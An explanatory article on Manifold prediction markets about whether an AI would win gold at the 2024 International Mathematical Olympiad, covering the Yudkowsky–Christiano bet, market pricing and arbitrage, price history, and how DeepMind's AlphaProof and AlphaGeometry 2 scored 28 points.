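# Manifold markets on an AI winning gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

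## The wager and the questions traders bet on

Manifold is a forecasting site where people bet play money on questions that other users write. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by 2024?*, the user Bolton Bailey asked whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the 2023 or 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Sixty-four people traded on the question, and it resolved NO on 1 January 2025. The closest any AI came was in July 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points on that year's problems, one short of gold.

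Bailey had copied the criteria from a much larger Manifold question about the contests up to 2025. That question let traders bet on a disagreement between two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Much of their disagreement depended on how the IMO awards medals.

### Scores and medals

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) reported that more than 600 students from nearly 110 countries competed in 2024, with two sessions of four and a half hours to answer six problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, with partial credit for incomplete solutions, so a perfect score is 42.

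The organisers set the medal thresholds after marking, so that about half the contestants get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about the top twelfth, which in recent years has meant solving four or five of the six problems, according to Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal performance*. Each problem is worth 7 points, so four complete solutions earn 28, one point short of the 2024 gold threshold of 29.

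### How a Manifold price works

Traders on Manifold bet mana (Ṁ), which they cannot turn into cash. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, everyone starts with Ṁ1,000 for free. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the question resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO, and a NO share does the reverse.

Suppose a YES share costs Ṁ0.50 and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance. The share is worth Ṁ0.60 on average by that estimate, so buying it brings an expected profit of Ṁ0.10 and pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 40% does better to buy NO, which pushes the price down. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) proves a general version of this for Manifold's pricing rule: even a cautious trader buys YES when the price is below their own probability, buys NO when it is above, and holds nothing when the two match. This is why people read a price of 40% as a 40% chance.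 The price is roughly an average of traders' opinions, with more weight on those who bet more.

A bet does not need another person on the other side. Manifold first matches it with any limit orders, which are standing offers at a chosen price, and then trades against an automated market maker. This is a program that holds a reserve of y YES shares and n NO shares. In the simplest case its price for a YES share is

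p = n / (n + y).

When a trader spends x mana on YES, the program turns the mana into x YES shares and x NO shares and adds both to its reserves. It then hands over q YES shares, where q is whatever number brings the product of the two reserves back to its old value:

(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn, which gives q = x(n + x + y) / (n + x).

Docs.rs' *prediction_market*, a third-party implementation of the rule, includes a small example from Manifold's documentation. The reserves start at 3 YES and 2 NO, so the product is 6 and the price is 2/5, or 40%. A trader spends Ṁ1 on YES, which raises the reserves to 4 YES and 3 NO. The program then gives the trader 2 YES shares to bring the product back to 6. That leaves 2 YES and 3 NO, for a price of 3/5, or 60%. The trader paid Ṁ0.50 a share, halfway between the old price and the new one. If the reserves had been a thousand times larger, the same Ṁ1 would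 hardly have moved the price.

The full rule keeps y^w × n^(1−w) constant, where w depends on the opening probability the creator sets. For a question that opens at 50%, w is one half and the rule reduces to the one above. Manifold's *Guide to YES/NO markets* (2022) dates this design to 15 March 2022. Older questions, probably including the large one about the contests up to 2025, started under a different system, in which later bets could change an earlier bet's payout.

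Manifold's prices have a good record on average: Rasooly and Rozzi report that questions priced near 40% had resolved YES about 40% of the time. But the prices are also fairly easy to move. In a sample of 817 Manifold markets, Rasooly and Rozzi raised some prices by 5 percentage points, lowered others by 5 and left the rest alone. The effect was still visible 60 days later, though it faded more in markets with more traders. The markets in their sample that had resolved by July 2024 finished with 47 traders on average, so Bailey's, with 64, was fairly ordinary in size.

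Whoever creates a question also decides how it resolves, though moderators can overturn the decision in exceptional cases. Besides YES and NO, a creator can resolve a question to a percentage or to N/A. In an example from Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, a market resolves to 30%, so 100 YES shares pay Ṁ30 and 100 NO shares pay Ṁ70. A resolution of N/A cancels the market and returns everyone's mana. The choice of judge therefore matters nearly as much as the wording for a question like "did an AI get gold?"

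### The wager

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano were debating how suddenly AI would advance, and they wanted a near-term prediction they disagreed on. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if the IMO Grand Challenge were met in 2024. The challenge was to build an AI that wins IMO gold with proofs a computer can check. Another participant said that forecasters on Metaculus, a rival site, gave this a chance of about 8% by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his own estimate was at least 16%.

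Christiano started with an estimate of 4%, based on his memory of the 2008 contest. Then he went through the ten IMOs from 2011 to 2020, imagining what a very good theorem-proving program could do with each. Gold looked unlikely in four of them, tough but possible in another four, and within reach in two. He had underestimated how often four solved problems were enough for gold. He raised his estimate to 8% for gold and kept 4% for the narrower claim that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

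The Grand Challenge had stricter rules than the bet that came out of it. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works with the proof-checking language Lean, summarised them in Manifold's *What year will the IMO grand challenge be completed?*. In his summary, the AI has to produce machine-checkable proofs of all the problems, its code has to be public before the first day of the contest, and the challenge's committee decides whether it has succeeded. Christiano took the bar to be gold, and his account adds that there is no partial credit and that the contest's time limits apply. Yudkowsky called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and Christiano did not care about it either, so they dropped it from their bet but kept the time limits.

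The terms became public in February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that had solved some formal olympiad problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and said Yudkowsky put it above 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated Yudkowsky's estimate as exactly 16%.

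The bet was for what Christiano called "epistemic credit", not money. Credit depended on how much probability each man had given to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so if an AI got gold, Yudkowsky would get log2(16/8) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI did, Christiano would get log2(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bit, which he rounded to an eighth. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, but would trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky after four contests without one.

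The imbalance only reflects the odds. Each man expected a small gain based on his own probability, about 0.04 bit for Christiano and about 0.05 for Yudkowsky. Christiano did not insist that anyone should double their trust in the winner, since neither man had thought about the IMO for long. One commenter suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005 as more sensible.

Christiano also wrote in advance that if an AI won only bronze or silver, he would not change his views and Yudkowsky would get no credit, unless Yudkowsky chose to make a prediction about those medals. Christiano's rough guess for "bronze or silver" was 20%, though he said he had hardly thought about it. A gold would have raised his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to something like 40%.

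Christiano doubted that gold was a good test of what the two men disagreed about. Some olympiad problems are hard for people but can be solved by mechanical methods, so an AI could get lucky with the selection. A commenter who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, thought this very likely. A geometry solver alone might earn 14 points, and solving the easiest combinatorics problem and one in algebra or number theory could then put gold within reach. Christiano accepted much of this, which was why he gave gold twice the probability he gave to an AI solving the hardest problem.

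### The questions and their judges

A commenter under Christiano's post announced a Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, created it under the username Austin. Its description quotes Christiano's post at length and adds one rule, that the market resolves YES if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledges that an AI has won gold. An update, which Chen credited to Christiano, limited the qualifying contests to those of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Chen later confirmed in a comment on the market's page that one man's acknowledgment would be enough even if the other disagreed, though Chen would first wait for them to try to agree.

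The two bettors were the judges. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on Manifold how he would decide. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. People could translate the problems into a formal language for it, as long as the translation would not have helped a human contestant. It would have 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and nobody could adjust it after seeing them. Only complete solutions would count. Under that last rule, an AI at the 2024 contest would have needed to solve five problems, because four are worth 28 points, one short of gold, and partial solutions would have earned nothing. The 2025 market resolved YES after that year's contest, with Christiano's confirmation.

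Bailey's question, the 2024 market, had a one-sentence description that set the same terms as Austin's market, but for gold at the 2023 or 2024 IMO. Bailey was the judge. After the 2024 contest, a trader asked Bailey to resolve the market NO immediately. Bailey agreed that NO was almost certain but declined. Austin's market ran to the end of the year, presumably to allow for a successful attempt being announced months after the contest, and Bailey chose to allow the same time on Manifold.

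The title of the 2024 market also confused people. A user called Primer pointed out that "by 2024", taken literally, excludes the 2024 contest, while the description includes it. Traders would then have been betting only on the 2023 contest. Van Doorn answered that all of these IMO questions used an inclusive "by", and Primer suggested changing it to "by end of". Bailey's title stayed the same, but Austin changed "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025" on 25 July 2024, the day Google DeepMind published *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

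Bailey created a second question on Manifold, *What will be the first year that an AI gets gold*, with one answer for each year from 2023 to 2032 and another for "Not by 2032". For this market, Bailey promised to defer to Austin and the two original bettors. If they said nothing, the AI's code had to be final before the problems came out, and the AI had to win gold before the end of the year in question. Proofs in ordinary language counted the same as formal ones.

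Van Doorn asked about a lower threshold in Manifold's *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?*, which resolves each year separately. Van Doorn promised to follow any verdict from a neutral party, such as the organisers of the AIMO Prize, a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad problems. Without one, Van Doorn would judge alone and not bet. The AI had to be trained before the contest, and a person or a proof checker had to be able to verify its proofs in a reasonable time. No neutral party gave a verdict for 2024, and Van Doorn resolved that year NO despite DeepMind's silver-level score, because of how long the system had taken.

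Van Doorn's Manifold market on the Grand Challenge itself resolves to the year in which a member of the challenge's committee announces a success. It resolves N/A if the challenge is cancelled, or if someone makes a serious claim of success and the committee does not respond for months.

A user called jack instead limited Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* to a single contest and set the deadline one month after it, to keep the published solutions out of an AI's training data. The AI could not use the internet, and a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems would not count.

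## How the price moved from 2022 to the NO resolution

The 2024 and 2025 markets had the same criteria but very different prices. Traders often quoted prices in their comments, and saved copies of the pages show a few more. Some of these prices have only approximate dates.

| When | 2024 market | 2025 market |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | – | 58%, then 40% |
| 2023 | 9% | 39% |
| Later in 2023 | – | 31% |
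| 25 July 2024 | – | 69% |
| 20 September 2024 | 13% | – |
| Autumn 2024 | – | about 70% |
| Around January 2025 | resolved NO | 81% to 85% |

### The early price

The 2025 market began far above the estimates of the two men whose bet it tracked. Christiano put the chance of gold at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%, but a commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* found the price at 58% and bet it down to 40%. The commenter thought the bet was "a steal on the merits", but it would tie up the mana for years.

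At a price of 40%, a NO share cost Ṁ0.60. To a trader who agreed with Yudkowsky's 16%, it was worth Ṁ0.84, an expected gain of 40%. Over nearly four years, that was about 9% a year, and a trader who was good at questions that closed within weeks could easily do better. Someone from Manifold acknowledged the problem in a reply and suggested remedies, including small interest-free loans, a fee on idle balances, and side markets on what the price would be a few weeks later.

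Not everyone thought 40% was absurd. One commenter guessed 30% on intuition, and another believed most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. In early 2023, one person bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026, according to a later comment in a LessWrong thread about Google DeepMind's result.

### Three prices that did not fit together

In a comment that seems to date from 2023, a trader on Manifold quoted the 2024 market at 9% and the 2025 market at 39%. The 2024 market covered the 2023 and 2024 contests, and the 2025 market covered those two plus 2025. The 30-point difference should therefore have been the chance that the first gold would come in 2025, but the first-year market priced that outcome at 17%. The trader asked who wanted to arbitrage, meaning to trade on the inconsistent prices for a sure profit.

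It would have taken three purchases:

- YES in the 2024 market for Ṁ0.09, which pays if an AI wins gold in 2023 or 2024
- YES on "2025" in the first-year market for Ṁ0.17, which pays if the first gold comes in 2025
- NO in the 2025 market for Ṁ0.61, which pays if no AI wins gold at any of the three contests

Exactly one of these shares will pay Ṁ1. The set costs Ṁ0.87, so the profit is Ṁ0.13, or about 15%. The only risk is that the people resolving the questions disagree about whether a result counts as gold.

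That offered little free mana. Over a wait of two and a half years, the 15% would have come to about 6% a year, and the purchases would also have moved the prices.

Suppose the 17% answer had its own pool under the simple product rule, with 100 YES and 100 NO shares when its price was 50%. Manifold's mechanism for questions with many answers is more complicated, so this is only an illustration. At 17%, the pool holds about 221 YES shares and 45 NO shares. Spending Ṁ20 on YES buys 88 shares and raises the price to 30%, where the arbitrage stops being profitable. The trader also needs 88 of each of the other two shares, which cost another Ṁ62 even if their prices don't move. The trader therefore ties up Ṁ82 until as late as the end of 2025 to get back Ṁ88, which gives little reason to hurry.

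Other comments on Manifold's first-year market show the same kind of gap. One, apparently a little earlier, noted that the 2025 market was at 38% while the first-year market implied 26%. Another gave 31% for the 2025 market and 24% for the first-year market (7% for 2024 plus 17% for 2025). It mentioned AI models that might have stayed secret for over a month since the 2023 contest, so it dates from late summer 2023 or after. The trader who wrote it thought 31% was too high and was betting NO in the larger market, which also narrows the gap but can lose.

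Manifold introduced loans that returned some of a trader's mana before a question resolved, but they took time to vest. Once 2023 had passed without a claim of gold, NO shares on 2023 were almost certain to pay Ṁ1, and one trader offered to buy them at Ṁ0.99 from anyone who wanted to sell before the question resolved.

The 2024 market's page also includes ChatGPT's attempt to relate the two prices, which Bailey apparently posted. ChatGPT treated gold in 2024 and gold in 2025 as independent events and concluded that the chance of gold by 2024 was still 40%. But a gold by 2024 also counts as a gold by 2025, so the chance of gold by 2024 has to be lower than the chance by 2025, unless the 2025 contest adds no chance of a first gold.

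### AlphaGeometry

In January 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a system that solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems within the contest's time limit. The best earlier system had solved 10, and the average human gold medallist had solved 25.9. A trader pasted a passage from DeepMind's announcement into the comments on Manifold's 2024 market without saying how it should affect the price. An earlier comment had linked to a discussion in which someone was planning an entry for the 2024 IMO Grand Challenge.

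The reaction under Christiano's post was stronger. In April 2024 another paper combined AlphaGeometry with Wu's method, an older algebraic technique for proving geometry theorems, to solve 27 of 30 problems. A commenter wrote that Yudkowsky "seems on track to win".

But geometry alone could not win gold. The 2024 contest turned out to have only one geometry problem, and AlphaGeometry did not cover algebra, number theory or combinatorics.

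### July 2024

The news that moved the 2025 market most came in two steps, each recorded with its price change in a note on the market's Manifold page. One note, marked "+20%", describes an online article, since retracted, which reported that DeepMind's systems had reached silver level at the IMO. The note describes the article as "possibly wrong, possibly embargo-breaking" and gives neither its publisher nor its date. (Under an embargo, journalists see a result early and agree to hold their stories until a set time.) The other note, marked "+30%", reads "It's over" and links to Google DeepMind's announcement of 25 July.

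The article was right about the medal. If the two labels are in percentage points, as they seem to be, traders who acted on the article gained from a good part of the rise before the official news, and those who waited for confirmation paid more.

Late on 25 July, a commenter in the LessWrong thread on Google DeepMind's result quoted the 2025 market at 69%. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky could now expect to win "over half a bit" of credit from Christiano, but was not sure how to work it out. On the terms of the bet, Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit with probability 0.69 and lose 0.13 bit with probability 0.31:

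0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13 ≈ 0.65 bit.

So the guess was right. When the two men made the bet, Yudkowsky expected to gain about 0.05 bit by his own estimate.

A rise in the 2025 market made sense because DeepMind had missed gold by a single point and had another year to improve. The 2024 market also rose, even though that year's contest was over and the best known score was too low for gold. One trader asked why the price had gone up in the past few hours and wondered whether people expected another group to reveal a better result.

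The best justification for the rise is probably that if DeepMind could score 28, a rival might have scored 29 or more and not yet announced it. Some buyers may also have seen a headline about DeepMind and bought YES without checking which contests the question covered. It took little mana to move a market this small, so a few such purchases would have been enough. None of the buyers explained their purchases in the comments.

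### Waiting for the end of the year

Bailey took about two months to turn down the request for an immediate NO. A saved copy of Manifold's page from 20 September, during that period, shows the price at 13%, with 54 traders and a volume of Ṁ20,000.

A YES resolution was unlikely at that stage. Some group would have to have finished an AI before the July contest, run it on the problems under acceptable conditions, reached gold, and kept quiet for two months. The group would then have to announce the result before January.

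Christiano later considered a version of the bet that would also have allowed late attempts. In his comment on Manifold's 2025 market, he wrote that letting an AI attempt the 2025 problems until the end of 2025 "would have been OK though messier", and that he would have raised his own probability from 8% to 10% to account for this. He made this increase of only two percentage points for a contest that had not yet taken place. The 13% on the 2024 market was for late attempts alone, since the contest had already ended without an AI winning gold.

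At a price of 13%, a NO share cost Ṁ0.87 and paid Ṁ1 on 1 January, a return of about 15% in a little over three months. The 2023 arbitrage offered the same percentage but required a much longer wait. Even a trader who thought there was a 2% chance of a late gold could expect to make nearly 13%.

The small profits available explain this price better than a long wait, which explained the odd prices of 2022 and 2023 but cannot account for this one. According to Manifold, the most successful trader in the 2024 market made Ṁ232 over the market's whole life, less than a quarter of what every new user got for free. The fifth most successful made Ṁ111. Few people will watch a question closely for that, and this one probably attracted even less attention because it looked settled.

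Moving the price took much more money in the 2025 market. In mid-September OpenAI published a post about a new model that reasoned at length before answering, and traders argued about why the price was "only at 70%". One explanation was the time limit, since more reasoning takes longer. Around then, someone placed an order to buy Ṁ10,000 worth of NO at 72%. NO costs Ṁ0.28 at that price, so the order covered about 35,700 shares. Buyers of YES would have had to spend about Ṁ25,700 to fill it before the price could rise above 72%, which is nearly as much as the total ever traded in Bailey's market. Later in the autumn another trader offered Ṁ10,000 for YES at 70%, with the comment "Loans are back, baby", according to Manifold.

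Manifold also briefly ran a version of the 2025 market that let winners withdraw cash. It closed that version because the resolution criteria were "not really good enough" for it, according to a reply to one trader.

By about January 2025 the play-money price was between 81% and 85%. A purchase of Ṁ5,000 of YES moved it only from 81% to 82%, according to Manifold. Some traders attributed the rise to OpenAI's o3, a newer reasoning model announced in December. One of them thought this was an overreaction, because DeepMind's system had caused the July jump and there had been no news of it since. An undated later copy of Manifold's first-year market shows 2025 at 82% and 2024 at 0.7%, so the gap of 2023 had almost disappeared.

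Small gaps still appeared. Around that time, a trader commented on Manifold that two standing orders, one in the 2025 market and one in a similar market for 2026, left about Ṁ246 of free profit. The top trader in Bailey's market earned slightly less than that.

### The resolution, and how the prices scored

Bailey's question resolved NO with a volume of Ṁ27,000. Ten of its 64 traders and about a quarter of the volume came after 20 September, two months after the contest. The 2025 market had about 2,900 traders and a volume of Ṁ5 million by July 2025, according to Manifold.

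The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where YES counts as 1 and NO as 0. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. With the NO resolution, the 9% price from 2023 scores 0.09² = 0.0081, and the 13% price from September 2024 scores 0.13² = 0.0169.

Both scores are good, but the later price scored worse even though traders by then knew how the contest had gone. The score is weaker evidence about the earlier price, because a single NO resolution isn't enough to tell which forecast was most reasonable at the time. In 2023, a forecast of 1% would have scored better than 9%, and a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04.

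Forecasters on Metaculus, who submit probabilities instead of buying shares, had been more sceptical from the start, though their question was different. The 8% by 2025 mentioned in Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate in November 2021 was a fifth of the 40% at which the early trader left Manifold's 2025 market. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which opened that March and is probably where the 8% came from, required the AI to be open-source. DeepMind's systems would have failed that condition whatever they scored. The 8% also ran to 2025, a year beyond Bailey's question, so its Brier score cannot be compared directly with those of the 9% and the 13%.

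The Metaculus question also asked for a date. On 8 October 2024, the median of 281 forecasters was July 2026, with a quarter of the probability before March 2025 and a quarter after October 2028. The early quarter is strange because the next contest was not until July 2025. Old forecasts are a likely cause. A trader in Manifold's first-year market had complained, apparently in 2023, that about 10% of the probability on Metaculus was on dates that had already passed.

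## What DeepMind's systems did at the 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind's 28 points came from two programs that worked separately. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, worked on the algebra, number theory and combinatorics problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry. One reason for the split was that Mathlib, Lean's main math library, has little plane geometry. That explanation comes from *Alphaproof*, a student's notes on a 2025 lecture by Thomas Hubert, a leader of the AlphaProof team.

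DeepMind gave only an outline of AlphaProof in July 2024. Hubert and his colleagues published the full method in Nature on 12 November 2025, according to Nature Asia (2025).

### From the exam paper to Lean

The IMO's organisers provided the problems, and Lean experts translated them by hand. DeepMind had a model that could translate problems automatically, but it made mistakes, and a mistranslated problem would have meant proving the wrong statement.

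The contest's first problem, P1, asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. (⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number.) The formal version had the set of all such α on one side of an equals sign and a blank on the other. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users, confirmed that the system had to fill the blank itself. Contestants don't get the answer either, so handing it over would have made the task much easier.

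Like P1, problems P2, P5 and P6 required an answer before a proof. For these four problems, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, propose hundreds of candidate answers. Gemini could run Python code and had some hand-written examples to follow, according to a passage of the Nature paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025). The team then discarded the candidates that were easy to disprove. For P1, "all integers" would be one such candidate, because with α = 1 and n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. The correct answer is the even integers.

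Gemini's candidates included the right answer to all four problems, so AlphaProof had the right answer to P5 but could not prove it. Before the Nature paper came out, the blog post *AlphaProof and the IMO* had raised the possibility that the candidates missed that answer. Its author had asked a later OpenAI model for 300 likely answers to P5, and the right one wasn't among them.

### The search for a proof

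People write Lean proofs as a series of commands called tactics, such as "use induction" or "simplify this expression". After each tactic, Lean computes what is left to prove. AlphaProof treats this as a game in which the position is what remains to be proved and each move is a tactic. In the Nature paper's scoring, AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so it looks for short proofs, whether or not people can read them.

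A language model suggests tactics, and a search program tries them. The method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The search mostly follows lines that look promising but also tries some it has rarely explored.

Unlike a move in a board game, a single tactic in a proof can create several new goals. Induction, for example, requires a proof for the first number and another for the step from each number to the next. The search therefore rates such a split by its hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the paper's authors. An induction with a first case that looks easy and a step that looks hopeless is rated as hopeless.

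The model first learned common tactics from the roughly 300,000 lines of proof in Mathlib. Mathlib has no olympiad-style problems, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million problems, or about 80 for each original.

Some translations changed a problem's meaning, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving the altered statement. It trained for weeks before the contest, and every proof that Lean accepted was used to train it further.

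AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations of the problem it was working on and practised on them in the same way. The resulting changes to its model applied only to that problem. For a problem about two numbers a and b, a variation might set b = 1 or ask for only half of the conclusion. When AlphaProof searched for a proof of the original problem, it was then more likely to try tactics that had worked on an easier variation. Hubert suggested that this step was crucial, and it probably accounts for much of the time AlphaProof needed. DeepMind's announcement gave no figure for the computing power used.

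### Geometry

AlphaGeometry 2 also combines a language model with a program that checks logic, called the symbolic engine, but it has its own formal language for points, lines, circles and angles. The engine starts with the facts in the problem and applies a fixed set of rules until nothing new follows (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). If the desired conclusion is among the results, the problem is solved.

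The engine often can't find a proof on its own, because the proof needs a point that the problem does not mention. The language model suggests one, and the engine runs again with it. If that fails, the model suggests others. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they have proved.

The engine alone solves 16 of 50 problems from the 2000 to 2024 IMOs, and the full system solves 42, compared with 40.9 for an average gold medallist. The model learned from about 300 million theorems that the engine derived from random diagrams, without any human-written problems. The new engine is also much faster than the old one. In one test, it took 3.4 seconds to finish a computation that had taken the old engine nearly 20 minutes.

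The 2024 geometry problem, P4, was to prove that two angles add up to 180°. The first AlphaGeometry, which had impressed forecasters that January, could not have tackled the problem as set because its language could not express equations of this kind.

### The six problems

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, marked the solutions for Google DeepMind under the IMO's rules. They gave all four solutions full marks.

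| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Points | Contestants with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | most |
| P2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 | about a third |
| P3 | Combinatorics | – | 0 | 8 |
| P4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 | most |
| P5 | Combinatorics | – | 0 | about a third |
| P6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | 5 |

AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Its proof used one extra point, E, placed on the line from the corner B through the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle so that angle AEB is 90°. This creates pairs of similar triangles that connect the two angles in the problem. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, human contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers instead.

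The other solving times are less clear. According to DeepMind's announcement, its systems solved one problem "within minutes" and took up to three days on the others. A mathematician in the 2024 Lean discussion took the quickly solved problem to be P4. But Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), which drew on a briefing by Hubert, counted that problem among the three AlphaProof solved. P2 took a few days, according to *AlphaProof and the IMO*.

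P2 is to find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The only answer is a = b = 1. The proof relies on remainders after division by m = ab + 1. Neither a nor b shares a factor with m, so by Euler's theorem there is a positive integer k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1.

Suppose the greatest common divisor settles at some value g. Take a large n that is one less than a multiple of k. Then a × aⁿ leaves remainder 1 when divided by m, and so does a × (−b), because −ab = 1 − m. So aⁿ and −b leave the same remainder, which means m divides aⁿ + b. By the same argument, m divides bⁿ + a, so it also divides g.

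Take a large n that is a multiple of k. Then aⁿ leaves remainder 1 when divided by m, so aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b. Since m divides g, it must also divide 1 + b. But m is ab + 1, which is larger than b + 1 unless a = 1, so a must be 1. The same argument with a and b swapped gives b = 1.

AlphaProof found essentially this argument, though it proved the second half first and added needless steps. Floris van Doorn, who ran the bronze market, pointed out in Wieser's thread that the proof starts by applying induction to the number 12, written as (10)+2. It then carries out the whole argument in the first case, and the induction step is trivial. Another commenter compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which would play pointless moves once it was certain to win. The comparison is loose, because AlphaProof lost a point for every extra tactic, though the penalty was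 the same however strange the tactic looked.

P6 was the most impressive result on paper. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any such function, which is 2. People solve it by proving general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, noted that none of the seven solutions to P6 in the organisers' marking guide looks like AlphaProof's. The Epoch AI writer doubted that this "grind it out" style would get far on more interesting mathematics.

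The two combinatorics problems were less suited to prolonged search. AlphaProof made no progress on P5, in which a snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns with hidden monsters in it. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, which is three. The problem needs almost no mathematical background, but DeepMind's team took more than a day just to state it in Lean. A "strategy" is easy for people to imagine but awkward to define, because it has to specify the next attempt for everything the snail might have learned so far.

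P3 concerns a sequence where, after an arbitrary start, each term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. The published solutions rely on the solver inventing some way to organise the sequence, usually a diagram. Hubert said the team thought AlphaProof might be close to proving an intermediate result worth one point. They let it run for another day, but it made no progress.

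### One point short

That single point would have brought the total to 29, the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. DeepMind could then have announced a gold-medal score, though it would not have satisfied Christiano's later rule that only complete solutions count.

In some other years, 28 points would have been enough. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI wrote that four full solutions had earned gold in three of the previous ten years, while the other seven had required five. Christiano later gave a lower estimate, saying that such a set of solved problems wins gold in 10–20% of years.

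Ten contests are too few to show that either figure is wrong. If the true rate were 15% and the years were independent, three or more such years out of ten would occur about 18% of the time. On either estimate, DeepMind's systems would usually have needed to solve a fifth problem to win gold, so the one-point gap makes 2024 look closer than it was.

The systems' chance of solving a fifth problem depended heavily on which problems were selected. By Epoch AI's count, only three of the last ten contests had two combinatorics problems at least as hard as P5. If either P3 or P5 had been a geometry problem, the total could well have been 35. But the systems were also lucky that P6 could be solved by brute force. If it had been a hard problem that couldn't, they would have scored 21.

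Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for AI because the gold threshold depends only on how hard the problems are for people, and different things are hard for AI systems. About a third of the contestants solved P5, which AlphaProof could not start, while only five solved P6, which AlphaProof solved. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if DeepMind entered it, almost all of it from the possibility that AlphaProof would grind through a favourable set of problems. Epoch AI gave a 5% chance of a solution that showed real creativity.

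DeepMind's silver-level score in 2024 included a harder problem, P6, than any of the five that won gold for different AI systems in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach of the US team, which go up in steps of 5. P6 in 2024 was rated 40, while the five problems from 2025 were all rated 25 or lower.

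## The arguments over what would count as gold

DeepMind's 28 points fell one short of the gold threshold, so even a judge who waived every other condition would have had to resolve the 2024 market NO. People still argued about how to treat the result, partly because the same questions would come up again at the 2025 contest. These questions also mattered immediately for van Doorn's bronze market, since 28 points was at the top of the silver range.

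### Time

The bronze market's original conditions did not mention a time limit. Around New Year 2025, van Doorn paused trading to hear arguments, but already strongly favoured NO. Van Doorn explained on Manifold that the question was meant to be whether an AI could beat the contestants who went home without a medal, and that three days of computing gave AlphaProof an unfair advantage over them.

Van Doorn also raised the objection that running time depends on how many computers you use, so a bigger cluster might have finished in the nine hours that contestants get. But van Doorn was sure that DeepMind had used a lot of computing power and would have loved to announce that it had finished in time. DeepMind's staff spoke of "silver-level performance" and did not say they would have won a medal. Van Doorn invited two of the main YES holders to object, but nobody in the comments argued for YES,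 and 2024 resolved NO. The YES holders had some cause for complaint, since the description they bet on had no time limit, but it did say that van Doorn would be the judge.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had made the same point in July, three minutes after the result appeared in Wieser's thread. He asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem, since the students would have solved far more with that much time. Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, replied that a medal probably had other requirements too, such as being human and under 20.

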